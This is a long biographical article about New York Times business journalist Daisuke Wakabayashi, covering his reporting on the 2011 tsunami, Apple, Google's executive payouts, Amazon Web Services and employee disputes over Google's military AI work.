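# Daisuke Wakabayashi: career and reporting

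## Career from Reuters to the Google beat

Daisuke Wakabayashi, known as Dai, is a business journalist at The New York Times. He covered Google from 2016 to 2022, then moved to Seoul to write about Asian business, and in February 2026 the Times named him its Asia business editor. Before joining the Times, he worked for Reuters and The Wall Street Journal in Japan and the United States. He has mainly covered large technology companies for most of that time. When Ellen Pollock, the Times's business editor, announced the 2026 appointment, she highlighted his 2018 investigation into the $90 million that Google agreed to pay a departing executive accused of misconduct and his 2023 investigation into an airport in Nepal. Her memo to the staff appears in Chris Roush's *NYTimes taps new Asia editor for biz news desk* (2026), on Talking Biz News, a website about business journalists.

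Wakabayashi graduated from the College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts and joined Reuters in 1999. He worked for the agency in Tokyo, Boston and Seattle, where he covered Microsoft, as Roush (2016) recounts in *NY Times hires Wakabayashi to cover tech*. This was an early example of a company beat, in which a reporter covers one company continuously, and he has mostly held such jobs since. Reporters who stay on one company for years have an advantage over those who drop in for a single story because they learn who has left the company and who might talk.

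### Tokyo

In 2008 he moved to the Journal's Tokyo bureau, where he covered the restructuring of Japan's struggling consumer electronics firms and Nintendo's efforts to stay relevant as the games business changed. He also covered the attempt by Masayoshi Son, the billionaire founder of SoftBank, to break into the American telephone market. *WSJ names new Apple reporter* (Roush, 2013) includes Jonathan Krim's summary of this work, written when Krim was the Journal's technology editor.

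He also covered odder subjects in Japan. In August 2010 the Journal ran his feature on men who took their virtual girlfriends, characters in a handheld dating game, on holiday to the seaside town of Atami. A MetaFilter discussion, *And with a flip of the switch I can turn her off* (2010), preserves part of it. Most hotels in Japan charge per guest, and some of the men paid double, up to $500 a night, to keep up the idea that they had company. The story is comic but includes some business reporting, since Atami was an old honeymoon resort that no longer drew enough newlyweds. Other features from these years dealt with smartphones that helped adulterers hide their affairs and English classes in which students recited Barack Obama's speeches.

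On 11 March 2011 a magnitude-9 earthquake off Japan's north-east coast caused a tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Wakabayashi spent the next year covering the aftermath. A month after the tsunami, he and a Journal colleague, Gordon Fairclough, published a long profile of Futoshi Toba, the new mayor of Rikuzentakata, a coastal city of about 23,000 people. A blog later reposted the profile as Fairclough and Wakabayashi's *Who am I?* (2012).

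Toba had been mayor for about a month when he watched from the roof of City Hall as water more than 12 metres high came over a six-metre seawall. His wife was at home, closer to the sea, and he stayed with his staff. More than 2,300 people, a tenth of the city, were dead or missing, and a third of the municipal workers had died. Fairclough and Wakabayashi describe him running what remained of the city from a school kitchen. He scrounged fuel, badgered officials by phone for temporary housing, and rejected the prime minister's suggestion to move residents inland for a while.

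Alongside the mayor's story, the article examines whether rebuilding the city made economic sense. Its population had been falling since 1970, more than a third of the residents were over 65, and the city still owed money for earlier schemes to attract tourists. The president of a sake brewery, one of the biggest employers, told the reporters there was little point in building a factory with nothing else around it. Toba responded by trying to show progress before the leading citizens gave up and left, and that work kept him from the morgue for weeks. The article ends with him at the morgue, identifying his wife's body and apologising to her for not having come to look.

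The profile was part of a Journal series, "Ruin and Rebirth". In June 2012 the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA) gave the series its award for feature writing and named Wakabayashi, then 35, journalist of the year. Both prizes were in its group for English-language newspapers that circulate widely in three or more countries. *Publishers honor WSJ reporter* (Roush, 2012) quotes the judges' praise for his "immediate snapshots of the frustration, danger and excitement" of covering the story. Pollock's 2026 memo links the award to his year covering Fukushima, which is slightly imprecise. The judges honoured coverage of the earthquake and tsunami, and Rikuzentakata is in Iwate prefecture, well north of the nuclear plant.

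SOPA's *2012 Winners List Group A* (2012) lists Wakabayashi as the only recipient for "Ruin and Rebirth", but the Rikuzentakata profile has a shared byline, and the newspaper didn't say which reporter did which part. A note at the end of the profile thanks a third journalist, Hitoshi Koreeda. Many of Wakabayashi's best-known articles also have shared bylines, so an outsider can seldom tell how much of the work is his.

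### The Apple beat

In July 2013 Krim announced that Wakabayashi would move to San Francisco to cover Apple. For the announcement, Wakabayashi described himself as a bad dancer and a worse karaoke singer, "a potential career killer in Japan".

Apple says little about a product before its launch, so reporters who cover the company depend on sources who will talk on background, which means the reporter may use what they say but may not name them. The Journal described such sources as "people familiar with the matter", and both of the Apple scoops that later helped Wakabayashi get his job at the Times relied on them.

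On 13 February 2015, Wakabayashi and Mike Ramsey reported in the Journal that several hundred Apple employees were working in secret on an electric vehicle, code-named Titan, and that an early design resembled a minivan. WFAE's *'Wall Street Journal': Apple Working On An Electric Car* (2015) quotes the central passage. Apple would not comment. The Financial Times had reported earlier that day that Apple was hiring car specialists, but Fortune's *Apple developing electric car* (2015) noted that the paper had left open the possibility that they were working on CarPlay, Apple's dashboard software. In September, the Journal reported that Apple meant to triple its team of 600 and "ship" the car by 2019. Smith (2015) explained in *Apple is aiming to ship an electric car by 2019* that "ship" here meant only that engineers would have settled the main features of the design. Apple ended the project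 in February 2024 without ever selling a car.

Wakabayashi's Apple Watch reporting is harder to judge. In June 2014 he wrote that Apple was planning several versions of a smartwatch for later that year, with more than ten health and fitness sensors, and that production would start in two to three months. In February 2015, with the watch due in April, he reported that executives had first imagined a device that could measure blood pressure, heart activity and stress. Apple had dropped most of these features because some of the technology was unreliable, some was too complex, and some might have drawn in regulators. MacDailyNews' *Apple Watch's challenge defining its purpose* (2015) reproduces his account that executives struggled as a result to say what the watch was for and settled on a little of everything.

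John Gruber (2015), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, read the second article as an attempt to defend the first. Production had not begun on the schedule Wakabayashi gave, and Apple listed just two health and fitness sensors, an accelerometer and a heart-rate monitor. Gruber argued that both articles could be right only if Apple had believed in June that it was about four months from shipping a watch full of sensors, then by September had dropped nearly all of them and delayed the launch by half a year. He found that hard to reconcile with the way Apple develops products, and thought it more likely that the June sources had known only an outdated plan.

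Gruber did not doubt that Apple had tried out such sensors, and he granted that the June article never mentioned blood pressure or stress. His argument depends on when Apple gave them up, and there he relied on his own sense of the company, which readers could check no better than Wakabayashi's sources. Still, the number of sensors and the production date were definite claims, and both were wrong. This is the usual weakness of reporting on background, because readers cannot tell how close the source was to the decision, or how recently. Eva Dou and Lorraine Luk also made the mistaken claim about ten sensors, in the Journal article that Gruber (2014) had quoted at the time.

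Wakabayashi was already writing about Google when he covered Apple. Before a patent trial between Apple and Samsung opened in March 2014, he wrote that Apple's real opponent was Google. Apple accused Samsung of infringing five software patents, and Samsung replied that four of the disputed features came with Android, Google's operating system for phones. The Benton Institute, an American organisation that follows communications policy, summarises the article among others on its page *Daisuke Wakabayashi*.

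### Google

Wakabayashi left the Journal in the summer of 2016, writing on Twitter, "It's been a blast covering Apple!" On 22 August the Times announced that it had hired him to cover Google from San Francisco, starting a week later. Dean Murphy, then its business editor, told the staff that the paper had first noticed Wakabayashi for his tsunami coverage. Murphy also praised his "aggressive coverage of Apple", citing the stories on the car and the watch.

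Google had reorganised the year before under a new parent company, Alphabet, and the beat also covered Alphabet's ventures that had little to do with search. On 25 October 2016 he reported that Alphabet was halting much of the expansion of Google Fiber, its high-speed home internet service, and cutting staff there, and that the division's head, Craig Barratt, was stepping down. Google Fiber's announcement that day, *Advancing our amazing bet* (2016), opens by describing five years of success and a "solid" business. Wakabayashi (2016), in *Google Curbs Expansion of Fiber Optic Network, Cutting Jobs*, put the retreat in the first sentence and the job losses in the second, and noted that Alphabet would not say how many jobs it was cutting. In January 2021 he wrote a similar story about Loon, which had tried for nearly a decade to supply mobile phone service from balloons in the stratosphere.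 Alphabet closed it because it saw no way to bring the costs down.

Wakabayashi covered privacy more steadily. A 2018 article under his byline contradicted the common view that regulation would weaken the big data companies. Its argument was that if the law requires companies to get permission before using people's data, people will tend to give it to names they know, so Facebook and Google will gain on smaller rivals. In June 2020 he reported that Google would begin deleting location history and web activity records after 18 months. The default applied only to new accounts, and he called the change limited.

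In August 2018 Wakabayashi and Kate Conger reported that hundreds of Google employees had signed a letter about a censored search engine that the company was secretly building for China. The employees wanted enough information to judge the ethics of their own work. That December he covered a hearing at which members of the House Judiciary Committee questioned Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, for more than three hours about China and other subjects. Google told the Senate in July 2019 that it had dropped the project.

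Wakabayashi came unusually close, for a Times news reporter, to giving his opinion of Google in an interview for "Tech We're Using", a column in which the paper's journalists talked about their gadgets. Pulse Uganda's reprint, *When the Tools of the Trade Are the Keyboard and Mouse*, omits the original date, but his remark that Google "turned 20 last year" places the interview in 2019. He said Google was going through an "identity crisis". It had begun as the anti-Microsoft, he said, and many long-serving employees had joined because it seemed to want to do some good as well as make money. That self-image was difficult to maintain when everybody else saw "Godzilla trampling across the internet landscape". He thought Google's indecision over China was a sign that the crisis had reached its business decisions. He added that there had been employee revolts and that he suspected there would be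 more.

He had good reason to say so, having spent 2018 reporting on staff protests over China, payments to executives and Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to interpret drone footage. More protests followed, including one over the AI researcher Timnit Gebru's departure in December 2020.

According to the same interview, he recorded phone calls only with permission, and paid a dollar a minute for transcription because AI services, which charged about a tenth as much, made too many errors. His mechanical keyboard was so loud that sources would stop and ask why he was typing so hard, afraid they had said something they shouldn't. For sensitive conversations he sometimes used pen and paper.

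By late 2020, the Google beat had become largely legal coverage. On 20 October, the Justice Department sued Google, accusing it of illegally protecting a monopoly in search. Prosecutors emphasized Google's deal with Apple, in which Google pays to be the default search engine on iPhones and earns advertising revenue from the searches. The government argued that the deal never gives rival search engines a fair chance at those users.

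Five days later Wakabayashi and Jack Nicas published an account of the 15-year-old deal, which the two companies had rarely discussed. They put Google's payments at $8 billion to $12 billion a year, up from $1 billion in 2014. That was probably more than Google paid anyone else, and it made up 14 to 21 percent of Apple's annual profits, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2020). Some of the evidence came from the government's complaint, including a note in which a senior Apple employee told a counterpart at Google that the vision was to work "as if we are one company".

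Federal judge Amit Mehta ruled largely for the government in August 2024. He found the agreements anticompetitive because the default setting shut out rivals. Users could switch, but almost no one did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech's Antitrust Catch-22* (2026). In September 2025 he barred Google from making such contracts exclusive but let it keep paying for the default position. The payments continue, at about $20 billion a year according to Kshirsagar's *Apple-Google AI Deal Brings Competition Policy Questions Into Sharper Focus* (2026).

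In January 2021 Wakabayashi and Tiffany Hsu reported on a second agreement, this one between Google and Facebook. Facebook had said in 2017 that it was testing a new way of selling online advertising, which would have threatened Google's hold on the market. Less than two years later it instead joined an alliance of companies backing a similar system of Google's. Wakabayashi and Hsu reported that Facebook had obtained favourable terms for joining. Executives at six other companies in the alliance told them that their own agreements lacked many of those terms.

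This deal has fared better in court than the one with Apple. Texas and other states sued over it in December 2020, alleging that it was an unlawful agreement between competitors. In September 2022 Judge P. Kevin Castel, in New York, dismissed that claim but let most of the states' other complaints about Google's advertising business proceed. By then Wakabayashi had left the Google beat for Seoul.

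## Investigations of Google's executive payouts and Amazon's cloud business

On 25 October 2018, The New York Times published Wakabayashi's most consequential article about Google, *How Google Protected Andy Rubin, the ‘Father of Android’*, written with his colleague Katie Benner. It described how the company had treated senior men accused of sexual misconduct. The article centred on Rubin, the creator of the Android phone operating system, who had left Google four years earlier with warm public thanks from Larry Page, then its chief executive.

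### The payment to Andy Rubin

A Google employee who had been in a relationship with Rubin told the company that he had coerced her into a sex act in a hotel room in 2013. Google investigated and found her account credible, Wakabayashi and Benner reported, and Page asked Rubin to resign. Google could have fired him and paid him little or nothing, but it agreed to a $90 million exit package, paid in instalments of about $2 million a month over four years. The last instalment was due in November 2018, a few weeks after the article came out.

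Rubin's case was one of three in the article. Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search division, resigned in 2016 after an investigation found a harassment complaint against him credible. He also left with a package worth millions. Singhal has denied harassing anyone. The third executive kept a highly paid job.

Wakabayashi and Benner drew on corporate and court documents and on interviews with more than three dozen current and former Google executives and employees, including some who had handled the cases. Most would not give their names because they had signed confidentiality agreements or feared retaliation. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at Google for more than a decade, did give her name. She said that colleagues hesitated to report misconduct because they suspected "the men will be paid and the women will be pushed aside". The evidence was stronger than in the Apple Watch stories because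 some sources had been close to the decisions, the reporters also had documents, and the central claim was a sum of money that others might later check.

Rubin replied on Twitter that the article contained "numerous inaccuracies" about his employment and "wild exaggerations" about his pay. He denied coercing any woman and called the allegations part of a smear campaign by his former wife during a custody dispute. His spokesman said that Rubin had left Google voluntarily and that nobody there had told him of any misconduct.

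Sundar Pichai responded for Google the same day in an email to all staff. He wrote that the company had dismissed 48 people for sexual harassment in the previous two years, including 13 who were senior managers or above, and that none had received an exit package. Android Authority (2018) pointed out that Pichai did not try to explain what had happened with Rubin. His figures also did not contradict the article, because Rubin left in 2014 and Singhal in early 2016, before the two-year period he cited.

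### The walkout and the shareholder suits

A week later, on 1 November, Google employees around the world walked out. Abril (2020), in *Alphabet to fund $310 million diversity initiative to settle sexual misconduct lawsuit*, puts their number at 20,000. Staff had protested over Project Maven earlier in the year, but no previous staff protest had been this large.

One of the employees' demands was an end to mandatory arbitration, which requires employees to take complaints against the company to a private arbitrator instead of going to court. The outcome usually stays confidential. Within days, Google made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault, and in early 2019 it dropped the requirement for other employee disputes. This was the article's most direct consequence, since the employees made the demand in response to it and Google quickly gave way.

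In January 2019 two pension funds, one for pipe-trades workers in northern California and one for a Teamsters local, sued Alphabet's directors and executives, and other shareholders soon filed their own suits. These were derivative suits, in which shareholders sue a company's leaders on the company's behalf and anything they win goes to the company. Unlike reporters, American shareholders can demand to inspect a company's records. According to the Superior Court of California's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2020), the lead plaintiffs' lawyers read 1,900 pages of internal documents before they filed their consolidated complaint. The documents Alphabet gave shareholders included minutes of the board and its pay committee, and executives' termination agreements.

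The suits added allegations that Wakabayashi and Benner had not reported. The article had said only that Singhal's package was worth millions; the shareholders alleged that the pay committee had approved $45 million. The suits also gave more detail about a $150 million stock grant, mentioned in the article, that Rubin received shortly before he left. *Google Gave Android Inventor Accused of Sexual Misconduct $150 Million Stock Grant* (Rosenblatt and De Vynck, 2019) reported that a revised complaint, made public on 11 March 2019, alleged that Page had awarded the grant without the board's approval and had obtained a "rubber stamp" from a board committee eight days later. This brought Page into the affair after months in which Pichai had taken most of the criticism.

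Louise Renne, one of the shareholders' lawyers, told Rosenblatt and De Vynck that the material confirmed the large payouts and Google's own findings of misconduct. The defendants denied the allegations. The case never reached trial, so no court has ruled on what Rubin did or what the directors knew. But Rubin's complaint that his pay had been exaggerated now looks weaker, because lawyers with access to Alphabet's own records also put his exit package at $90 million.

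Alphabet's board handed the claims to a committee of two outside directors, Roger Ferguson and Ann Mather. The board judged both to be independent, though the shareholders were suing them. In December 2019 the committee concluded that pursuing the claims was not in Alphabet's interest and proposed mediation.

The two sides filed their settlement on 25 September 2020, and Judge Brian Walsh gave it final approval that November. In its best-known term, Alphabet promised to spend $310 million on its own diversity programmes over ten years. No shareholder received any of this money, though the Los Angeles Times headline *Google parent to pay $310 million over handling of sexual harassment case* makes it sound like damages. Insurance Journal's *Alphabet Settles Suit Over Executives’ Exit Pay, Coverups Linked to Sexual Misconduct* (2020) lists the four purposes of the spending: training more technologists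 from underrepresented groups, hiring and keeping them, improving workplace culture, and helping underrepresented people to succeed in business. *Building on our workplace commitments* (Naughton, 2020), the email in which Google's head of personnel told employees about the deal, doesn't mention the ten-year period.

Other settlement terms relate more directly to what Wakabayashi and Benner had found. Google already refused severance to people it dismissed for misconduct, but Rubin had resigned. The company extended the ban to anyone under investigation for sexual misconduct or retaliation. It also agreed to report the outcome of any case against an executive to the board's audit committee. Arbitration also became optional at Alphabet's other companies, such as the driverless-car firm Waymo. The settlement also limits Google's use of non-disclosure agreements so that employees can talk about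 what happened to them, according to *In re Alphabet Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

The New York Times' *Alphabet Settles Shareholder Suits Over Sexual Harassment Claims* (2020) traced the wave of lawsuits to the paper's own report on the $90 million. That account is fair but incomplete, because many of the shareholders were also suing over a flaw in Google+, the company's social network, that may have exposed users' private data for about three years. The Wall Street Journal had revealed that flaw earlier in October 2018, and the settlement resolved both complaints.

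The diversity commitment remains in place, though such commitments have since fallen out of favor with companies. Liedtke (2025) reported in *Google scraps diversity hiring goals* that Google scrapped some of its diversity hiring targets in February 2025, when more than half of the commitment's ten years remained.

### "Prime Leverage"

On Sunday 15 December 2019, the Times put another long investigation by Wakabayashi on its front page, this time under his name alone. "Prime Leverage" was about Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents computing power and software to other companies. The Rubin investigation had uncovered a secret, but much of what AWS did was public, and the argument since has been over how to describe it.

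AWS had $25 billion in sales in 2018 and was three times the size of its nearest competitor, Microsoft. Software firms sell their products through AWS because their customers already use it. Amazon also sells its own versions of many of those products, so the firms compete with the platform's owner. Wakabayashi (2019) opens *How Amazon wields power in the technology world*, the syndicated version of the article, with the example of a company called Elastic.

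Elastic was a start-up in Amsterdam with about 100 employees. It made Elasticsearch, a free, open-source tool for searching and analysing data, whose code anyone may use, copy and change. Companies like Elastic usually earn money from customer support or paid extras. In October 2015 Amazon announced its own paid service running Elasticsearch, although customers could already get Elastic's product through Amazon Web Services. Within a year, Wakabayashi wrote, Amazon was making more money from the software than Elastic was. When Elastic added premium features in 2018 and restricted what companies like Amazon could do with them, Amazon duplicated many of them and offered them for free. In September 2019 Elastic sued Amazon for using the name Elasticsearch for its service.

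Amazon had other advantages as the owner of the platform. AWS customers' main page listed about 150 services, all of them Amazon's own. Customers could add one with a single click and pay for it on their existing bill, while adding an outside product took more work. Customers who committed to a certain level of spending got a discount, but only half of what they spent on outside firms' services counted towards that level. These are the article's strongest parts because they are specific and any AWS customer could check them.

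The evidence of harm is weaker. Wakabayashi gives no source for the claim that Amazon overtook Elastic's revenue within a year, and several similar comparisons are estimates by rivals or their former employees. He also reports that Elastic had gone public and grown to 1,600 people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Amazon was stifling its business. He answers that firms could not easily measure how many customers they had lost or how many investors the threat of Amazon had deterred. That may well be true, but it also makes the size of the damage very hard to establish.

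### Amazon's rebuttal and the open-source critics

Andi Gutmans, an AWS vice president, replied on the AWS Open Source Blog that the article was "skewed and misleading". He accused Wakabayashi of deciding on his story in advance, ignoring most of what Amazon had told him and leaving out favourable comments from partners. Gutmans wrote that customers had repeatedly asked AWS to run open-source software for them, that AWS contributed to many such projects, and that it had not copied anyone's software. In his view, a few companies that had built businesses on open-source projects now wanted to be the only ones free to profit from them.

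The article contradicts some of this. Wakabayashi quotes Amazon's description of the strip-mining charge as "silly and off base", which Gutmans repeated almost word for word on the blog. He also includes Gutmans's point about companies wanting to be "the only ones" to make money from the projects. Gutmans named Databricks as one of AWS's satisfied partners, and the article quotes the Databricks chief executive saying that AWS had helped his sales. Still, the article gives far less room to favourable voices than to critical ones.

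The two sides were partly using the word "copying" in different senses. Amazon ran Elastic's code, and the licence allowed it to. Tom Krazit, a technology journalist, thought Wakabayashi had not given this enough emphasis. In Mostly Cloudy's *For The New York Times, a swing and a miss*, he objected above all to the phrase about Amazon "lifting other people's innovations", since the purpose of a permissive licence is to let other people use the code. He compared Amazon's versions to a supermarket's own-brand goods, which are cheaper and often good enough. He also noted that MongoDB, another company the article presented as harmed by Amazon, had just reported better revenue than expected, and that Snowflake, whose chief executive appears in the article among those with complaints, did not sell open-source software.

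Krazit thought AWS deserved scrutiny, but he feared that a flawed article would make it easier for big technology companies to dismiss the press. He overstated how late the words "open source" first appear, placing them about two-thirds of the way through. In the syndicated text, they appear a little before the middle, still long after the talk of strip-mining.

Other readers split along similar lines. Ben Golub, a former chief executive of the software company Docker, said in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon hits back at claims it's abusing open-source software* (2019) that Amazon's practice was perfectly legal and was making it almost impossible for open-source companies to earn a steady living. Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, was unimpressed by both sides. In *The Main Event* (2019), he had little sympathy for companies that gave permission and then complained when Amazon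 used it, but he expected people to offer less open-source code the more often AWS incorporated it into its business.

### How he reported it

In January 2020 Wakabayashi discussed the article on Screaming in the Cloud, a podcast about cloud computing. The host, Corey Quinn, advised companies on their AWS bills, and Wakabayashi had quoted him in the article. Quinn calls himself a "cloud economist". Wakabayashi used that title in a draft, but his editor refused to print it.

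Wakabayashi said he had spoken to 40, 50 or 60 people. In almost 20 years of covering technology, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, he had never seen companies so afraid to talk about another company. They attacked Amazon freely on background, but when he asked them to repeat it on the record, he got "a total whitewashing". He therefore gave little weight to the happy partners Amazon offered him. He accepted that some were happy, but doubted that even they would be frank with the Times. His suspicion is reasonable, but if praise for Amazon may simply be fear, hardly anything a partner says in public can count against the article.

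Wakabayashi said the Times spent a week before publication going over every detail with Amazon and added some of its objections to the text. He complained that companies "play games", for example by offering an executive who will speak only on background and then publishing a long rebuttal. He thought it misleading to suggest that Amazon had had no chance to respond. Gutmans had made a slightly different charge, that Wakabayashi heard Amazon out and then ignored most of what it said. The article itself is a better answer to that charge, because it includes Amazon's replies.

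Wakabayashi also stressed that Amazon had not asked for any corrections. This is some evidence that the article was accurate, since the company had gone through it line by line, but it does not settle the dispute over "copying". Gutmans had flatly contradicted the article on that point in public without asking the Times to change it.

Wakabayashi partly conceded the complaint about open source. He said he had expected it, and compared the subject to a religious war whose whole history no newspaper article could capture. He admitted that he had given critics more ammunition by explaining open source through a coffee shop that gives away coffee and hopes to sell pastries. His drafts had gone further into the differences between licences, but his editor, Pui-Wing Tam, told him that "if we're talking about licensing, we've lost", and kept pressing him to step back from the detail and write about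 Amazon's power. That is sound advice for a general newspaper, and it probably made the article easier to read, but following it meant cutting the detail that Krazit found missing.

Wakabayashi also volunteered that the Times was an AWS customer, which the article had not disclosed and perhaps should have. He had not thought to check, which he called "probably" a shortcoming. Quinn replied that nobody who had seen Amazon's reaction would think Wakabayashi had gone easy on the company, and there is no sign that he did. But a disclosure lets readers judge that for themselves, and the Times had other such ties. It used Google's cloud, which competes with AWS and belongs to the company Wakabayashi covered every day. A later press release, Elastic (2022), lists The New York Times among the users of Elastic's software.

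He was less apologetic about the criticism in general. He said he felt uncomfortable when a company told him it loved a story, because it probably meant he had not been critical enough. He was the only Times reporter assigned to Google, which had hundreds of people in communications.

### Elastic and Amazon since 2019

The licensing detail that Tam had cut soon became the centre of the dispute. In January 2021 Elastic announced that new versions of Elasticsearch would no longer be open source. Its founder, Shay Banon, explained why in Elastic's post *Amazon*, where he ends one grievance after another with "NOT OK". The new licence was meant to stop companies from selling Elasticsearch as a service without working with Elastic.

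Amazon responded by taking the last open version of the code and developing it separately, as the old licence allowed. In *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*, AWS pointed out that Elastic had promised in 2018 never to change the licence on that code, and rejected the idea that Amazon had forced it to do so. Amazon's version became OpenSearch, which Willison's *Elasticsearch is open source again* dates to April 2021. This left Amazon, which had been accused of strip-mining open source, maintaining the open version of software that Elastic had created and now sold under a restrictive licence.

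The trademark suit ended in February 2022. Digital Commerce 360's *Elastic settles trademark lawsuit against Amazon's cloud unit* (2022) reported that Amazon agreed to stop using the name Elasticsearch for its services and projects, and that the companies did not disclose the other terms. In August 2024 Elastic again added an open-source licence option. Banon wrote in the announcement that the 2021 licence change had been painful but had worked. He said Amazon was committed to its own version, most of the confusion over names was gone, and Elastic had even been AWS's partner of the year.

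Wakabayashi had reported software companies' claims that Amazon was stifling the growth of would-be competitors and forcing them to change how they did business. Elastic's experience supports the second claim much more than the first. Elastic kept growing, but because of Amazon it went to court and moved away from open-source licensing for more than three years, roughly as Mitchell had predicted. In May 2025, Elastic announced a five-year agreement with AWS to jointly develop and sell products. At the end of that year, it was promoting the partnership at Amazon's annual conference. Wakabayashi had reported that the conference's main speech was nicknamed "The Red Wedding" because a new AWS feature often meant hardship for some start-up.

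## Reporting on artificial intelligence at Google

Wakabayashi's reporting on artificial intelligence grew out of his coverage of Google and mostly concerned disputes between the company and its employees. Three of his articles on the subject drew wide attention. He wrote the first, in April 2018, with Scott Shane, a national security reporter in Washington, and the other two with Cade Metz, who covered AI for the Times.

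### Project Maven

In *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported that more than 3,100 Google employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, which the Pentagon had begun the year before. The reporters noted that the programme's analysis of drone video could also help to aim strikes. The signatories told Sundar Pichai that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked him to pull out and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology".

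The technology website Gizmodo had already revealed Google's contract in March. Shane and Wakabayashi reported the letter and the number of people who had signed it, which showed how far opposition had spread inside the company. The Times published the letter alongside the article.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* excerpts Google's side from the article. The company called its work on Maven "non-offensive" and acknowledged that any military use of machine learning "naturally raises valid concerns". Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, had defended the deal at a companywide meeting. A spokesman said that most of the signers had added their names before Google had a chance to explain the situation. Opposition continued, and by May the letter had more than 4,000 signatures and about a dozen employees were reportedly resigning, according to The Week's *Project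 Maven*, which relied on Gizmodo.

Google's description of the technology as "non-offensive" did not really contradict what Shane and Wakabayashi had written. Software that labels objects in a video does not fire weapons, but an officer can use the labels to choose a target. Google and the signatories disagreed about whether this made the company responsible for the resulting strike.

In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The Times article deserves some of the credit for this, though it is hard to say how much, because employees were already passing the letter around before the paper wrote about it, and Gizmodo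 kept up its own reporting.

Google removed its pledge on weapons from its public website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). That July the company signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototype AI tools for the Pentagon, one of four such deals with AI companies. Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the planned uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting". In April 2026 Google agreed to let the military run its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with such agreements, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026).

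Google's staff wrote to Pichai again. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their letter: "We know that these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes." Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) reported more than 600 signatures, and there were about 1,000 by early May. This time Google did not give way, and it told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the American military.

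Under the agreement, Google's models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers and other experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon, and that Google must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, spent two months trying to stop the deal and then left. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted the AI principles "haven't changed". That is hard to reconcile with the deletion of the weapons pledge.

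Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that staff now had less influence because layoffs had weakened them and because, after 2018, Google had shut down its internal social network and many of the mailing lists they had used to organise. The shutdowns matter for journalists too. Shane and Wakabayashi had a letter that thousands of people inside Google had read and could talk about, whereas in 2026 a DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues did not know a letter existed.

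The dispute has since moved to London, where DeepMind has its headquarters. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, an engineer there, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. On 12 November two unions asked a British government body to confirm that they had enough support among DeepMind staff to trigger a ballot on recognition. The company says it has acted in good faith throughout, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The vote had yet to take place at the start of December. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, while DeepMind argues that a union may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay.

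### Timnit Gebru and the Ethical AI team

Two years after the Maven protests, Google had a dispute over a research paper with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, which studied bias and other harms of AI systems. In 2020 she and six co-authors, four of them at Google, submitted a paper on large language models to an academic conference. These models learn to produce language by analysing enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. The paper, which became famous for calling them "stochastic parrots", warned that some of this text is biased or hateful and that the models may repeat it. Google's search engine already relied on such a model.

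In late November a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Kacholia then sent Gebru's manager a list of objections, with instructions to read it to her but not hand it over. The objections were that the paper treated some topics "casually" and made the technology look too bleak. Gebru wrote a six-page reply and asked how she might revise the paper.

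On Tuesday 1 December she sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to make sure that her team could cope. In the second, to a group for women at Google Brain, the AI laboratory to which her team belonged, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told her colleagues that its diversity paperwork was a waste of time.

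Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the message to the group were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her.

Metz and Wakabayashi (2020) published their account on 3 December under the headline *Google Researcher Says She Was Fired Over Paper Highlighting Bias in A.I.* They had interviewed Gebru and read the paper and her email to the group. A Google spokesman declined to comment, so they took the company's position from a note to staff by Jeff Dean, who oversaw its AI research. Dean wrote that Google respected "her decision to resign" and that the paper had overlooked recent work on reducing bias. They reported that Gebru had said she would resign after an interval if Google did not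 explain itself.

They did, however, write as though she had set that condition in her email to the group. A Bloomberg report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity*, distinguished that email from her message to an executive. The distinction matters because Google cited both her ultimatum to the executive over a paper and her scathing email to colleagues as reasons for parting with her.

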